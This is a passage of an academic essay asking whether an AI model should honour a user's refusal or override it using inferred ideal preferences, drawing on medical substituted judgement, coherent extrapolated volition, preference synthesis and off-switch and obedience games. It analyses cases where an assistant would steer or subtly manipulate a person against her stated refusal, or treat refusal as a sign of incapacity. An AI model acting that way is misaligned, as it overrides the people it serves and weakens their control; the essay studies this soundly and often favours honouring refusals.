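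Phillips and Wendler, in *Clarifying substituted judgement* (2014), are more cautious about a similar case. They say the answer depends on why the patient avoided needles, since the patient may have valued a life without them. They also restrict their account to patients who left no definitive instructions and don't object to the treatment. Without this restriction, a predictor could dismiss a written refusal of injections by attributing it to fear.

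Funer and Hempeler give two reasons for ranking a recorded decision above a prediction. The decision is more direct evidence of what the patient wanted, and making it was an act of self-determination. They quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who call advance directives "performative, not merely evidentiary".

The argument from evidence depends on how good the record is. Earp and colleagues report that an early prototype, built with different machine-learning methods, reached an accuracy of up to 70.6%. Suppose there are only two options, a predictor with that accuracy errs independently of the directive, and a clear, recent directive matches what the patient would want 90% of the time. When the two disagree, the directive is right about 79% of the time. If the directive is old and vague and right only 60% of the time, that figure falls to 38%.

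The argument from self-determination doesn't depend on these numbers. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates the question of what a patient would have decided from the moral claim that others should act accordingly. A better algorithm helps only with the first. Even at 99% accuracy, it would be estimating what the patient would have decided, although she had already made a decision.

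A conflicting prediction is still a good reason to look more closely at the record. If the patient can answer, the doctor should ask her. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (2026) says inferred preferences must not replace a patient's current account, and cites an ethics committee's warning that digital traces don't automatically count as an expressed wish. If she can't answer, the people responsible for her can check whether the directive covers this treatment, whether she understood the facts when she wrote it, and whether she later changed her mind.

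The predictor could help relatives find evidence. In their 2024 proposal, Earp and colleagues imagine one that cites an old email in which a man says he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate. If he wrote it after a directive asking for every possible treatment, his relatives could read it and judge whether he had changed his mind. They can't examine a bare probability of 90% in the same way. Earp and colleagues also warn that language models can sound confident even when they are wrong, which could lead people to give a prediction too much weight.

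A predictor could do more good before the patient loses capacity. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion that the predictor draft a directive for the patient to edit and approve. Ana's assistant could similarly list the activities it predicts her refusal covers and let her correct the list. Once she approves it, the assistant can rely on her decision instead of its prediction.

### When disagreement becomes incapacity

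A closed list protects Ana only if its categories stay narrow, and incapacity is easy to interpret too broadly. One of the four abilities required for capacity is appreciating one's situation. If the assistant describes Ana's situation as loneliness, her reply that she isn't lonely looks like a failure to appreciate it.

The same mistake can arise in a Bayesian model. Suppose the assistant initially puts the chance that Ana lacks capacity at 3%, and assumes that people without capacity refuse at random, half the time. With her original numbers and β at 5, a capable Ana would refuse about 21% of the time, so her refusal raises the probability of incapacity only to about 7%. If the assistant is instead certain that the change would be worth +30, it expects a capable Ana to refuse only about once in 400 times, and her refusal raises the probability of incapacity to 86%. The difference comes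 entirely from the assistant's greater confidence in its own plan, since it has no further evidence about her mind.

The Mental Capacity Act guards against this with the principle that an unwise decision doesn't by itself show incapacity. An assistant could follow the same principle by leaving the refusal out of its evidence about capacity and relying on other signs, such as whether Ana can explain what the dinners would involve. But an assessor can't ignore the reasons people give. Someone who refuses dinner because they believe the television has poisoned the food may well be ill. Whether Ana is lonely, though, is a matter of judgement, and an assessor could easily mistake an unusual opinion about it for a symptom.

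Testing only people who refuse creates another bias. Suppose 1,000 capable people refuse an offer, 1,000 accept it, and the test wrongly fails 5% of capable people. If the assistant refers only those who refuse for testing, the test voids about 50 valid refusals and no acceptances. Assessing people before the offer would remove this asymmetry, but someone who wants to be left alone would then face repeated examinations.

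An independent assessor helps only if they are willing to disagree with the assistant and have evidence that the assistant didn't select. A busy assessor who approves almost every referral adds little protection. Earp and colleagues want institutional policies that keep clinicians and relatives responsible for treatment decisions, but they also discuss the worry that families may find it hard to resist an algorithm's apparently direct answer. The operator can audit the assistant by comparing how often it questions the capacity of people who refuse and of people who accept. A large gap would be suspicious but not conclusive, since some illnesses may make people refuse more often. An audit would also reveal a pattern only after the assistant had overridden many people.

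Perhaps the best safeguard is to make a finding of incapacity less useful to the assistant. The last step of the procedure requires whoever decides for Ana to start from her earlier instructions. If she recorded her refusal while she clearly had capacity, a later finding that she lacks it leads back to the same refusal. Someone who never recorded a refusal has less protection, because the person deciding for them would have to work out what they would have wanted, and might well ask the assistant.

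## Weighing the refusal against inferred ideal preferences

A relative estimates an ideal preference when deciding for an unconscious patient based on what the patient would have wanted. Under the weighing design, an assistant makes the same kind of estimate for people who are conscious and have already refused.

The earlier calculations treated Ana's refusal as a noisy report of U, the value to her of being steered. If U means value by her ideal preferences, her refusal may not track it, because those preferences may differ from her present ones. Suppose the two match with probability q, and that when they don't, she is equally likely to refuse whether the change would be good or bad for her. With a prior of 0.9 and β at 5, a q of 1 gives the earlier expected value of −4.3, and the assistant complies. With a q of 0.5, the expected value is +3.7 and the assistant overrides her, as it does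 for any q below about 0.8. Her refusal is therefore weaker evidence the more likely the assistant thinks it is that idealisation would change her preferences.

A refusal may also indicate how Ana wants to be idealised, or that she doesn't want to be idealised at all, rather than serving as evidence about U.

### Why look past what people say?

People are often grateful to someone who helped them despite their refusal. A friend says she needs no help moving house and is relieved when two people turn up anyway. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) describes a thirsty person who wants to drink from a glass but would stop wanting to on learning that it holds poison. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009), a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. In both papers' examples,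 the better-informed desire looks like an improvement, and a helper who served the original one would not benefit the person.

Enoch describes a case of actual override. You are about to cross a bridge, not knowing that it is unstable. We share no language, so I can't warn you in time, and I hold you back while you object. Holding you back seems permissible because you would have agreed if you had known about the bridge. When an interpreter arrives and you thank me, your thanks are good evidence that I was right, since you are judging the rescue by the values you had before it.

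### The diamond and the dinners

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), the best-known proposal for an AI that acts on ideal preferences, begins with an example of a mistake like these. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition", meaning what he would want under better conditions.

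Yudkowsky describes in four ways what would go wrong if Fred got box A. Fred would be disappointed, and he would later wish he had chosen B. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" and named A only because he guessed wrong. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for B.

All four descriptions are true of Fred. Suppose Ana knows what the dinners cost, who attends and how other solitary people have felt after trying them. The last two descriptions don't fit her, because she hasn't mistaken solitude for a means to something else and no simple fact would change her answer. The assistant can claim at most that she would be happier with company and would later approve of the change. But the change itself would have shaped that approval, whereas Fred's taste for diamonds stays the same whichever box he opens.

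Fred's problem can also be solved easily by telling him, which Yudkowsky lists among the ways to help. Once Fred knows, he asks for box B and the conflict disappears. This wouldn't work for Ana, who already knows the relevant facts and still refuses.

Yudkowsky's idealisation does more than add facts. It aims at what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". Ana might change her mind after another month of thought, or she might secretly wish she were more sociable. But if she has thought about it for years and has no such wish, it's hard to see where the assistant's 0.9 comes from, other than its own opinion about how people should live.

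Yudkowsky measures the distance of an extrapolation by how hard the result would be to explain to the person. At a short distance, they would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At a medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument, and at a long distance they would find the result incomprehensible. He thinks friends should act only on short-distance extrapolations, because people extrapolate badly and are too inclined to interfere with others for their own good. On his view, if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, their friend should accept that decision.

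He doesn't apply this rule to a superintelligent machine. If a genie explains why a wish would be fatal and then grants it because Fred insists, it hasn't helped Fred. That seems right for fatal wishes, but an assistant that manages a calendar is much more like the friend. It is guessing from limited evidence, and a quiet evening won't seriously harm Ana.

### What happens to people who object

Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal for humanity as a whole. The system would act where the extrapolated wishes of many people strongly agree. Yudkowsky rejects starting from each individual's extrapolated wishes, arguing that people could later move from a collective arrangement to an individual one but not back. So anyone who applies the idea to Ana alone is adapting it.

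Parts of the proposal favour refusals. Yudkowsky writes that the system should "listen carefully for 'no'", and that as an extrapolation gets more distant, its advice to act should lose force faster than its warnings against acting. If Ana's assistant counted only 20% of the possible gain but all of the possible loss, steering her would be worth 0.9 × 10 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2 even before she spoke, so it would leave her alone.

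But the "no" in that passage comes from people's extrapolated selves, who warn them against things they would regret. It could block something Ana asked for as easily as something she refused. Yudkowsky gives her present decision some weight, but it can be overridden if her future self would predictably be horrified by it. Later in the essay, he says he now regards the rules about coherence and influence as part of a possible future arrangement, and perhaps not of the initial design.

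He considers people who would object to the whole exercise. If the system learned to predict people, and then predicted that they wouldn't want a machine without an immortal soul to predict them, he expects the attempt to fail early and harmlessly. More generally, if people wouldn't, after extrapolation, want the system to act on their volitions, it replaces itself with something they prefer or shuts down. He calls this an escape hatch that needs no special code. But the system must extrapolate the objectors' volitions to find out whether to use it, and their objection counts only if they would still hold it after extrapolation.

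A reader named Christian Rovner raised a related worry with Yudkowsky, that the system could coerce individuals who disagreed with the majority. Yudkowsky conceded that nothing in the design ruled this out. His safeguard was a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject all of it, so a single objector could not opt out. He declined to write in a bill of rights because he thought that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. That is a good reason for programmers not to set rights for everyone, but a weaker argument against honoring Ana's refusal, which she wrote herself and which covers only her.

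One clause in Yudkowsky's proposal does give a refusal a role. He wants people's wishes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so the process should include only the desires a person would want it to include. The system has to determine whether Fred wants a desire counted before it works out what Fred wants. If Ana says "ignore how I feel on Sunday nights when you work out what I want", she is expressing a meta-preference about the extrapolation, which belongs at this step. "Do not extrapolate me" belongs there too, as the extreme case in which she wants nothing included.

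### Armstrong's synthesis of preferences

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, has worked out in more detail how a system might combine preferences and meta-preferences. His programme leaves most of the inference to the AI, while people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method of synthesis (Future of Life Institute, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, 2019).

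The basic unit is a partial preference, a comparison that someone makes in their own mind between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. The system elicits these preferences with short hypothetical questions, because long questioning could create new ones, and gives each a weight. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, the system then sorts the preferences by meta-level and combines them from the top down, updating its method after each level. The result is a utility function, which assigns a score to each possible history of the world.

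Suppose the assistant finds that Ana prefers company to solitude with a weight of 6, because she sometimes misses having someone to talk to, and solitude to company with a weight of 4. On balance, company wins by 2. There are at least three places where "do not change me" could enter:

- As a meta-preference, it endorses her present habits and increases the weight on solitude. If the weight rises by a quarter, to 5, company still wins by 1. If it doubles to 8, solitude wins by 2.
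- As an ordinary preference about how change comes about, it counts only against steering. With a weight of 3, it leaves company ahead by 2 but puts steering her towards company at −1.
- As a preference about her own identity, it could get special protection. Armstrong suggests that the system might combine identity preferences with something close to a minimum instead of a sum. If steering scored +10 on Ana's wish to be a better friend and −3 on her wish to stay as she is, the sum would be +7 but the minimum would be −3.

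The third is where the synthesis comes closest to protecting her refusal, but only if a designer decides that the refusal concerns her identity. In the other two places, the refusal has a finite weight. Armstrong accepts this because he thinks a weakly held meta-preference shouldn't automatically overrule a strong lower-level preference.

"Do not extrapolate me" fits much less well, because the procedure requires each meta-preference to refer only to levels below its own, and this one refers to every level, including its own. Preferences about the synthesis can change how it works, for example by giving simple preferences extra weight, but the system first combines those preferences by the standard method, even if they are preferences against that method. Refusing any synthesis at all is a self-referential preference, and Armstrong leaves that problem open. He expects most people to say "no"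 when a machine tells them what they really prefer. He suggests involving them in the construction and, if the result seems safe enough, perhaps having the AI subtly manipulate them towards it. That manipulation would make the refusal an obstacle for the system to remove.

*Some Comments* objects that people often say things about meta-reasoning that would be disastrous if implemented, so adding more levels of it makes an untrusted AI less trustworthy. The objection is sound for sweeping instructions like "always do what a wiser version of me would do". It applies less to "do not extrapolate me", because the assistant can comply by not extrapolating. The order of aggregation is also unsettled. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory preferences and reports that this suggested a possibly cleaner way of combining them.

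### Which Ana decides?

Yudkowsky and Armstrong both allow for wishes about how to extrapolate someone, but neither settles who confirms a wish not to be extrapolated. Suppose Ana says "don't use a model of my ideal self to decide whether to listen to me". If the assistant checks whether an idealised Ana would endorse this, it does what she refused, and the actual Ana's word decides nothing even if the idealised Ana agrees. If she adds "and don't use the model to decide whether that request counts", the assistant faces the same problem in deciding whether to honour the addition. If it instead lets the actual Ana decide, her refusal binds whatever the model implies, and a design meant to weigh refusals treats this one as a constraint.

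"Leave me as I am" is slightly different, because an assistant can silently consult a model of Ana without changing her, and so without breaking the refusal. But if the refusal holds only when the idealised Ana endorses it, its authority comes from the idealised Ana and not from the actual Ana who spoke.

A defender of weighing can reply that every design involves some idealisation. The designer of a hard constraint has to decide whether Ana was joking, talking in her sleep or answering a question she had misheard, and does so by asking what she would have said if she had been awake and had heard properly. If this small amount of idealisation is legitimate, the two designs differ only in how much they use. Yudkowsky adds that the process needn't be circular. A designer can't ask which definition of wisdom you would choose if you were already wiser, but can start from your current self, ask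 which definition you would choose if you knew a little more, and repeat until the answers stop changing.

That reply shows that the regress can end, but where it ends depends on where it starts. If the process starts with the current Ana and she refuses, there is no second step, and a system that takes one anyway has overruled her. Yudkowsky grants that different starting definitions may lead to different stable results, and that handing decisions to humanity is still a decision by the programmers. Finding out that Ana was joking settles what she refused, which is a separate question from whether she ought to have refused it.

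Someone who prefers the constraint can accept a mixed design, in which the assistant infers Ana's other preferences, such as her taste in films, but treats this one refusal as binding. The best objection is that Ana may be wrong about what she is refusing. If she thinks that extrapolation involves strangers reading her messages, holding her to her refusal resembles handing Fred box A. But, as under the presumption design, the assistant can correct her and ask again. The actual Ana then decides with better information, and the assistant doesn't have to infer what she would decide. This works only for information that someone can pass on in a conversation, not for what she might learn from ten years of living differently.

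The assistant might also defer to the actual Ana because it is uncertain what the ideal Ana would want, but this reason weakens as the assistant becomes confident in its model of her ideal preferences, which is the problem of fully updated deference.

### Can an ideal self advise the actual one?

Ideal preferences have a longer history in moral philosophy, where full-information accounts define a person's good by what she would want if she knew everything relevant. In a review of the main critique of these accounts, Norlin (1995) describes the standard as a full intellectual and imaginative understanding of one's situation and of the ways one's life might go. The "Ideal Advisor" is the person who has this understanding.

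Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with choices between very different lives, such as a religious or a secular one. Each life would make us a different person with different values, so she asks how we could compare the pleasures and loves of those people. According to Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati concludes that the judgements of our fully informed selves lack authority over us. One reason is that the full information account identifies a person with her current motives, but her ideals may conflict with them. Beaulieu replies that ideals are themselves motives, so the informed self can take them into account. This answers the worry for someone who wishes she were braver. It helps the assistant only if Ana has an ideal of being sociable. If her ideal is self-sufficiency, that ideal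 counts against steering her.

It is also unclear whether such an adviser could exist. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable, and Murphy (1999) quotes his point that the limitations it removes help to shape our capacity to value things as we do. To judge Ana's options fairly, for example, her adviser would have to know first-hand what it is like to live quietly and what it is like to have friends round every week. But vivid memories of years of company may make a quiet evening dull for the adviser, in which case she would not know what it is like for Ana.

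A weaker version of the ideal avoids some of this. Peter Railton proposed that something is good for me if my fully informed self, thinking about my situation, would want me to want it. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that such a self can't want me to want what it would be irrational for me to want, so its advice can't go beyond what it could reliably convey to me. On this view, Ana's informed self can't want her to want the dinners if nothing the assistant could tell her would make it reasonable for her to want them. The assistant may still explain what it knows. Sobel's woman with the sweetheart could accept an explanation of why the marriage would fail, so the restriction doesn't rule out her case.

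Idealisation also needs a justification. If what is good for Ana is independent of her responses, better information makes her a better judge of it. But according to a passage quoted in *Against Utilitarianism*, a post about Sobel's argument on the forum LessWrong, typical defenders of idealisation think the response a person would have under ideal conditions makes something good for them. If so, they can't justify idealisation by its accuracy, and have to explain why a hypothetical Ana's response should determine what is good for the actual Ana. Their best answer may be that Ana herself cares about not acting on mistakes. That is plausible for poison and diamonds, but less so for a change of character that she has considered and rejected.

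Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that nobody can forever try to approximate the self they would become in ideal conditions, because people also have to create themselves, often here and now. Ana's refusal could be an act of self-creation. Suppose that she might reasonably have gone either way before she spoke, and that by refusing she committed herself to a quiet life. Her refusal then didn't report her ideal preference, accurately or inaccurately, because there was no fact about that preference before she refused. The Bayesian model can't represent this, since it treats U as fixed before she speaks and her words as evidence about it.

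### "She would have agreed"

Even a perfect prediction that an ideal Ana would agree to the dinners might not give the assistant permission. Enoch sets out two standard objections to hypothetical consent. Actual consent works because someone exercises a power they have, and an unexercised power has no effect. A runner who would have won if she had entered the race doesn't get the medal.

His second objection, the Transitivity Argument, applies closely to the weighing design. Suppose steering Ana is permissible because her ideal self would consent, and her ideal self would consent because company would be good for her. If "because" is transitive, steering is permissible because company would be good for her, and the consent is unnecessary to the justification. An assistant that says "this is what you would really want" then gives no more justification than one that says "this would be good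 for you", though it sounds more respectful.

Enoch notes that hypothetical consent could still serve as evidence, just as asking what Jesus would do can help a Christian find the right act without making it right. That is enough for a weighing design to estimate Ana's good, but using a model of her will as evidence doesn't by itself amount to respecting her will. Enoch also argues that hypothetical consent can do more than supply evidence in some cases, when it reflects a person's deep commitments, though it can't replace having the final say. The unconscious patient is the easiest case because she can't exercise that say, and in the bridge case there was no time to ask.

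### The same behaviour, opposite preferences

Even if the philosophical difficulties have answers, the assistant still has to find Ana's preferences before it can idealise them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that her behaviour can't reveal those preferences without further assumptions about how it departs from them. The formula used earlier for refusals illustrates the problem, because it depends only on the ratio U/β.

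If U and β both change sign, their ratio stays the same, and so does every prediction. A negative β describes someone who tends to pick the worse option. If the change is worth −10 to Ana and β is 5, she refuses it 88% of the time. She refuses it just as often if the change is worth +10 and β is −5. Her refusals could mean that she dislikes company and usually acts in her own interest, that she would love company but usually acts against her own interest, or that she has no preferences about company and follows a fixed routine.

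Preferring the simplest explanation, the Occam's razor of the title, doesn't solve the problem, because the perverse Ana's description is longer by little more than a minus sign. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach the same conclusion about systems that try to learn people's biases along with their preferences, since without limits on the kinds of error people make, a system can't determine whether it has learned the biases correctly. They add that a designer could build in the biases psychologists have already found, but might leave out an important one.

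Talking to Ana doesn't settle which interpretation is right, because what she says is also behaviour. The perverse Ana says "leave me as I am" exactly when she wants the opposite. Unlike the earlier problem of dividing a discrepancy between two biases, this one can arise even when her words and choices agree perfectly.

The result leaves room for value learning, since people understand each other every day, but value learning needs an assumption that the data can't supply. Armstrong's programme supplies one by defining preferences in terms of the comparisons people make in their own minds, which are more than outward behaviour. Another possible assumption is that people usually mean their considered refusals. A designer who adopts it decides how far to trust refusals before collecting any data, and the weight the model gives them partly reflects that decision. The constraint design also needs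 assumptions, but fewer, because the assistant has to know only what Ana's words forbid, not what she would ideally want.

### Replacing the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would hold a general assistant to the standards of a good assistant instead of to a person's preferences, for several reasons. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, that preferences change over time and with context, and that people may be unwilling to trade some of their values off against each other. If Ana has never weighed her privacy against her occasional loneliness, the weights of 6 and 4 describe a trade-off the assistant made up. In their view, learning a reward function is still reasonable for narrow tasks where people are willing to make such trade-offs. Choosing a flight is probably one of those tasks.

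The people affected would negotiate and agree on the standards for an assistant with a wide remit. These standards might require the assistant to correct Ana's factual mistakes and to give an honest opinion when she asks, but forbid it from trying to reform her after she has refused.

This approach moves the disagreement to the people who write the standard. They might agree on a paternalistic one, perhaps because many of them worry about a lonely parent, and Ana would be only one of many people with a say. They would also have to write exceptions for cases where following a refusal would be disastrous, which brings back some of the weighing. But they would do that weighing in advance and in writing, so Ana could read the exceptions before she gave the assistant her calendar.

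## When complying does better than inferring

An assistant that gives Ana's refusal no authority of its own, and aims only at what is good for her, can still have a reason to comply, because she may have information it lacks and its model of her may be wrong. Much of the mathematical work on when deferring to a person leads to better results starts from a simple game about an off switch.

### The off-switch game

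*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is uncertain of U, the value to a human of an action it could take. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the human, and it moves first. It can act without consulting her, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, and she then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

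The robot's incentive to let her decide, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U. A perfectly rational human allows the action exactly when it isn't bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is then never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, because she lets the robot take good actions and stops it from taking bad ones. Δ is positive even if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good.

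For Ana's assistant, steering her at once is worth +7. Suppose it can instead ask her and must follow her answer. If she never errs, she accepts the change when it is worth +10 and refuses it when it is worth −20, so asking is worth 0.9 × 10 = +9. Δ is therefore +2.0, the expected loss (0.1 × 20) that her refusal prevents.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a noisily rational human, using the same formula as the one for Ana's refusals.

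| Ana's noise level β | Value of a binding answer | Δ | What the assistant prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (she never errs) | +9.0 | +2.0 | To ask |
| 5 | +7.9 | +0.9 | To ask |
| 10 | +6.3 | −0.7 | To steer her without asking |

In the last row, Ana's mistaken refusals lose 2.4 on average, while her correct ones save only 1.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't show the child a big red off switch. A robot also has no positive reason to wait if it thinks the human's choice to press the switch is as unrelated to U as a lightning strike.

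The assistant's own uncertainty matters as much as Ana's reliability. If it were certain that the change was worth +10, a binding answer from her at β = 5 would be worth only +8.8, and it would rather not ask. When the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

where π′(U) is how quickly the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the event that she goes against the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she went against that guess at random. The first makes up for this loss to the extent that her choices respond to U and the robot is unsure of it.

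A designer could therefore make the assistant ask more often by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. With a prior of 0.7 instead of 0.9, it would ask even at β = 10, since Δ would be +3.4. But if 0.9 was right, she loses 0.7 on average when it lets her decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same trade-off in general. The robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and extra uncertainty loses more value when the robot has more actions to choose from.

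### Asking is not the same as complying

In the game, the human's answer is binding because a robot she has switched off can't act. Ana's assistant still controls her calendar after she says no, so it has to decide whether to ask and, if she refuses, whether to comply.

For a single question, the two decisions agree. When steering looks worthwhile beforehand, the formula for Δ simplifies to

Δ = −P(refuse) × E[U | refuse]

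At β = 5, Ana refuses 21% of the time, and steering her after a refusal is worth −4.3, which gives a Δ of +0.9. Asking a binding question is worthwhile exactly when the assistant would have complied with a refusal even if it weren't binding. Asking therefore stops being worthwhile at a β of about 7.5, where the assistant also starts to override her.

However, the agreement doesn't last once new evidence arrives. Suppose the assistant asks, hears "no" and complies, and Ana then looks up a social club. In the earlier model of words and searches, one search raised the expected value of steering her to +1.5, so an assistant following the plain evidence rule would now steer her despite her refusal. It had a good reason to let her decide, but it needs a separate rule, such as a constraint, to stick to her decision.

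If the answer isn't binding, however, asking leaves the assistant no worse off by its own calculation. At β = 10, it could ask Ana, hear her refuse and steer her anyway. She might well mind this more than not being asked.

If refusals are binding but the assistant can choose whether to ask, the assistant at β = 10 steers her before she has said anything. A designer who makes refusals binding should therefore also require the assistant to ask before it tries to change someone.

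### Relaxing the game's assumptions

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a user wants an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether it has legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Legacy code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Modern code is worth +5 on version 2.0 and −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer.

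If the AI always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user and the AI are both rational and want the same thing. The whole improvement comes from the case where the user would have refused working code because they didn't know which code the AI had.

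Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer if the human's information covers everything relevant in its own, and never needs to defer if its information covers everything relevant in the human's. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, showing the user the full version number instead of just its first digit raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the AI stops deferring on one of the two types of code. Letting the AI send a few more messages can also make it defer less. But if it can tell the human everything it has observed, there is a best policy under which it always defers.

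That last result gives some support to the step in the presumption procedure where the assistant sends Ana all its corrections at once and lets her answer stand. But the result assumes that she reasons perfectly about what she reads and that everything the assistant has observed fits into a message. Garber and colleagues also still assume that the person and the assistant share a goal, that asking carries no penalty and that there is only one round. According to their review, earlier work had relaxed each of these three assumptions separately.

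Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot is uncertain about what the human wants. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), that uncertainty comes from learning. The human first sends the robot some of her preferences, such as which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto, and the robot estimates her utility from them. The main result is still that the robot defers to a human who makes mistakes only when it is uncertain about what she wants. In 1,000 simulations, the robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its single best estimate, as Benavoli and colleagues say a neural network would, never deferred. Robots that kept an approximate probability distribution sometimes did, and it made little difference which approximation they used.

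Benavoli and colleagues also allow for a penalty on communication. At β = 5, asking Ana gains 0.9, so the assistant shouldn't ask if the question would annoy her by more than that. But in this game the alternative to asking is acting, so her wish not to be bothered would lead the assistant to steer her without saying anything.

Benavoli and colleagues' version also covers people who can't tell two options apart or who have several competing goals. Uncertainty remains necessary for deferring to someone who makes mistakes. The version still models only one exchange between the human and the robot, and it assumes that both know the prior, which the researchers concede is unlikely in practice.

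*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) adds a second robot. Each robot can act directly or ask for supervision, and neither is certain which game they are playing. In some of these games, a robot becomes more inclined to ask as the human becomes less rational, because its gain from acting alone depends on what the other robot does. So if Ana's assistant and her sister's were planning the same evenings, a designer could not use the single-robot result alone to predict how often either would ask.

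### Obedience against inference

These games are mainly about whether a robot will leave a decision to a human. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies what a robot should do with an order it has already received. In each round, a human orders the robot to take one of several actions, and the robot either obeys or does something else. The value of an action a is a weighted sum of its features, θᵀφ(a). The human is noisily rational and knows the weights θ, which are unknown to the robot.

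A blindly obedient robot does whatever she orders. Another robot uses all her orders so far to estimate θ, then takes the best action under that estimate. Milli and colleagues prove that if its model is right, a robot that uses the full Bayesian estimate never does worse on average than the obedient one in any round. The two behave identically only if the human is perfectly rational. When she isn't, the obedient robot repeats her mistakes, while the other can recognise an order that doesn't fit the rest.

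When a human's orders are noisier, the inferring robot learns more slowly but eventually gains more. In the long run, it follows an order only when the ordered action is the best one. In Ana's case, a fully trained assistant would override her whenever it disagreed with her.

This is a strong result for weighing, but it measures success only by θ, which never changes and gives no weight to being obeyed. If overriding Ana is bad in itself, the obedient robot looks better. The set-up also can't represent a robot that changes what the human values, which is what Ana objects to. And the proof assumes that the robot's model of the human is correct.

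### When the robot's model is wrong

The model can have the wrong noise level, β, and Milli and colleagues find that how much harm this does depends on how the robot estimates the weights, θ. A maximum-likelihood robot ignores its prior and picks the weights that would make the human's orders most probable. In the noisily rational model, those probabilities depend only on θ/β. A robot that assumes twice the true β therefore estimates weights twice as large. These rank the actions in the same order, so the robot behaves just as it would with the right β.

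The full Bayesian robot doesn't have this protection, because β determines how far the evidence can move it from its prior. Ana's assistant, for example, complied at β = 5 and overrode her at β = 10. A maximum-likelihood assistant would compare only how probable her refusal is if the change is bad and if it is good. Even at β = 10, she refuses a bad change 88% of the time and a good one only 27% of the time. At any noise level, a refusal is more probable if the change is bad, so the assistant complies.

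Milli and colleagues also prove that if any robot that infers preferences this way would follow the human's first order, the maximum-likelihood robot would too. They therefore suggest that the maximum-likelihood robot may be safer than the theoretically optimal one, because it gives people the benefit of the doubt early on.

The maximum-likelihood robot can comply well with orders even though Benavoli and colleagues' robot, which also had a single best estimate, never deferred. Benavoli and colleagues' robot was deciding whether to let the human choose, and it calculated no benefit from doing so because it treated its estimate as certain. The maximum-likelihood robot has already received an order and fits its estimate to that order.

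The protection has limits. A maximum-likelihood assistant would comply with Ana even if it had excellent grounds for a prior of 0.999, and it would obey the toddler in the car. The proof also assumes one noise level for all the evidence. Suppose the assistant has heard Ana refuse, with a β of 5, and has seen her search for a club once. If it assumes a β of 20 for searches, the two signals together are more probable if the change is bad, but if it assumes 5, they are more probable if the change is good. Getting every β wrong by the same factor doesn't change the decision, but misjudging how reliable words are compared with searches can reverse it.

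A more serious error is to leave something the human cares about out of the assistant's model. Suppose the assistant can arrange zero, one or two dinners a month for Ana, and its model includes only how much she likes company. Under this model, two dinners are best if she likes company and none if she doesn't. If Ana asks for exactly one, her request doesn't fit the model in either case, so the assistant treats it as a mistake and arranges none or two. She may in fact enjoy company but find a second dinner exhausting, and the model doesn't account for exhaustion.

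Milli and colleagues simulated robots with ten possible actions and noisy human orders (β = 2). Robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than if they had obeyed blindly. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the right model, but still eventually reached the maximum benefit. So a designer who is unsure which features matter to Ana should include too many rather than too few.

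Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot first obeys every order during a trial period, or burn-in. For each order, it checks what it would have done if that were the only order it had ever received. A maximum-likelihood robot with an adequate model should find that it would nearly always have obeyed. If it would often have disobeyed, its model probably lacks something, and it should keep obeying. In simulations with a burn-in of ten orders, a robot that used this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were missing.

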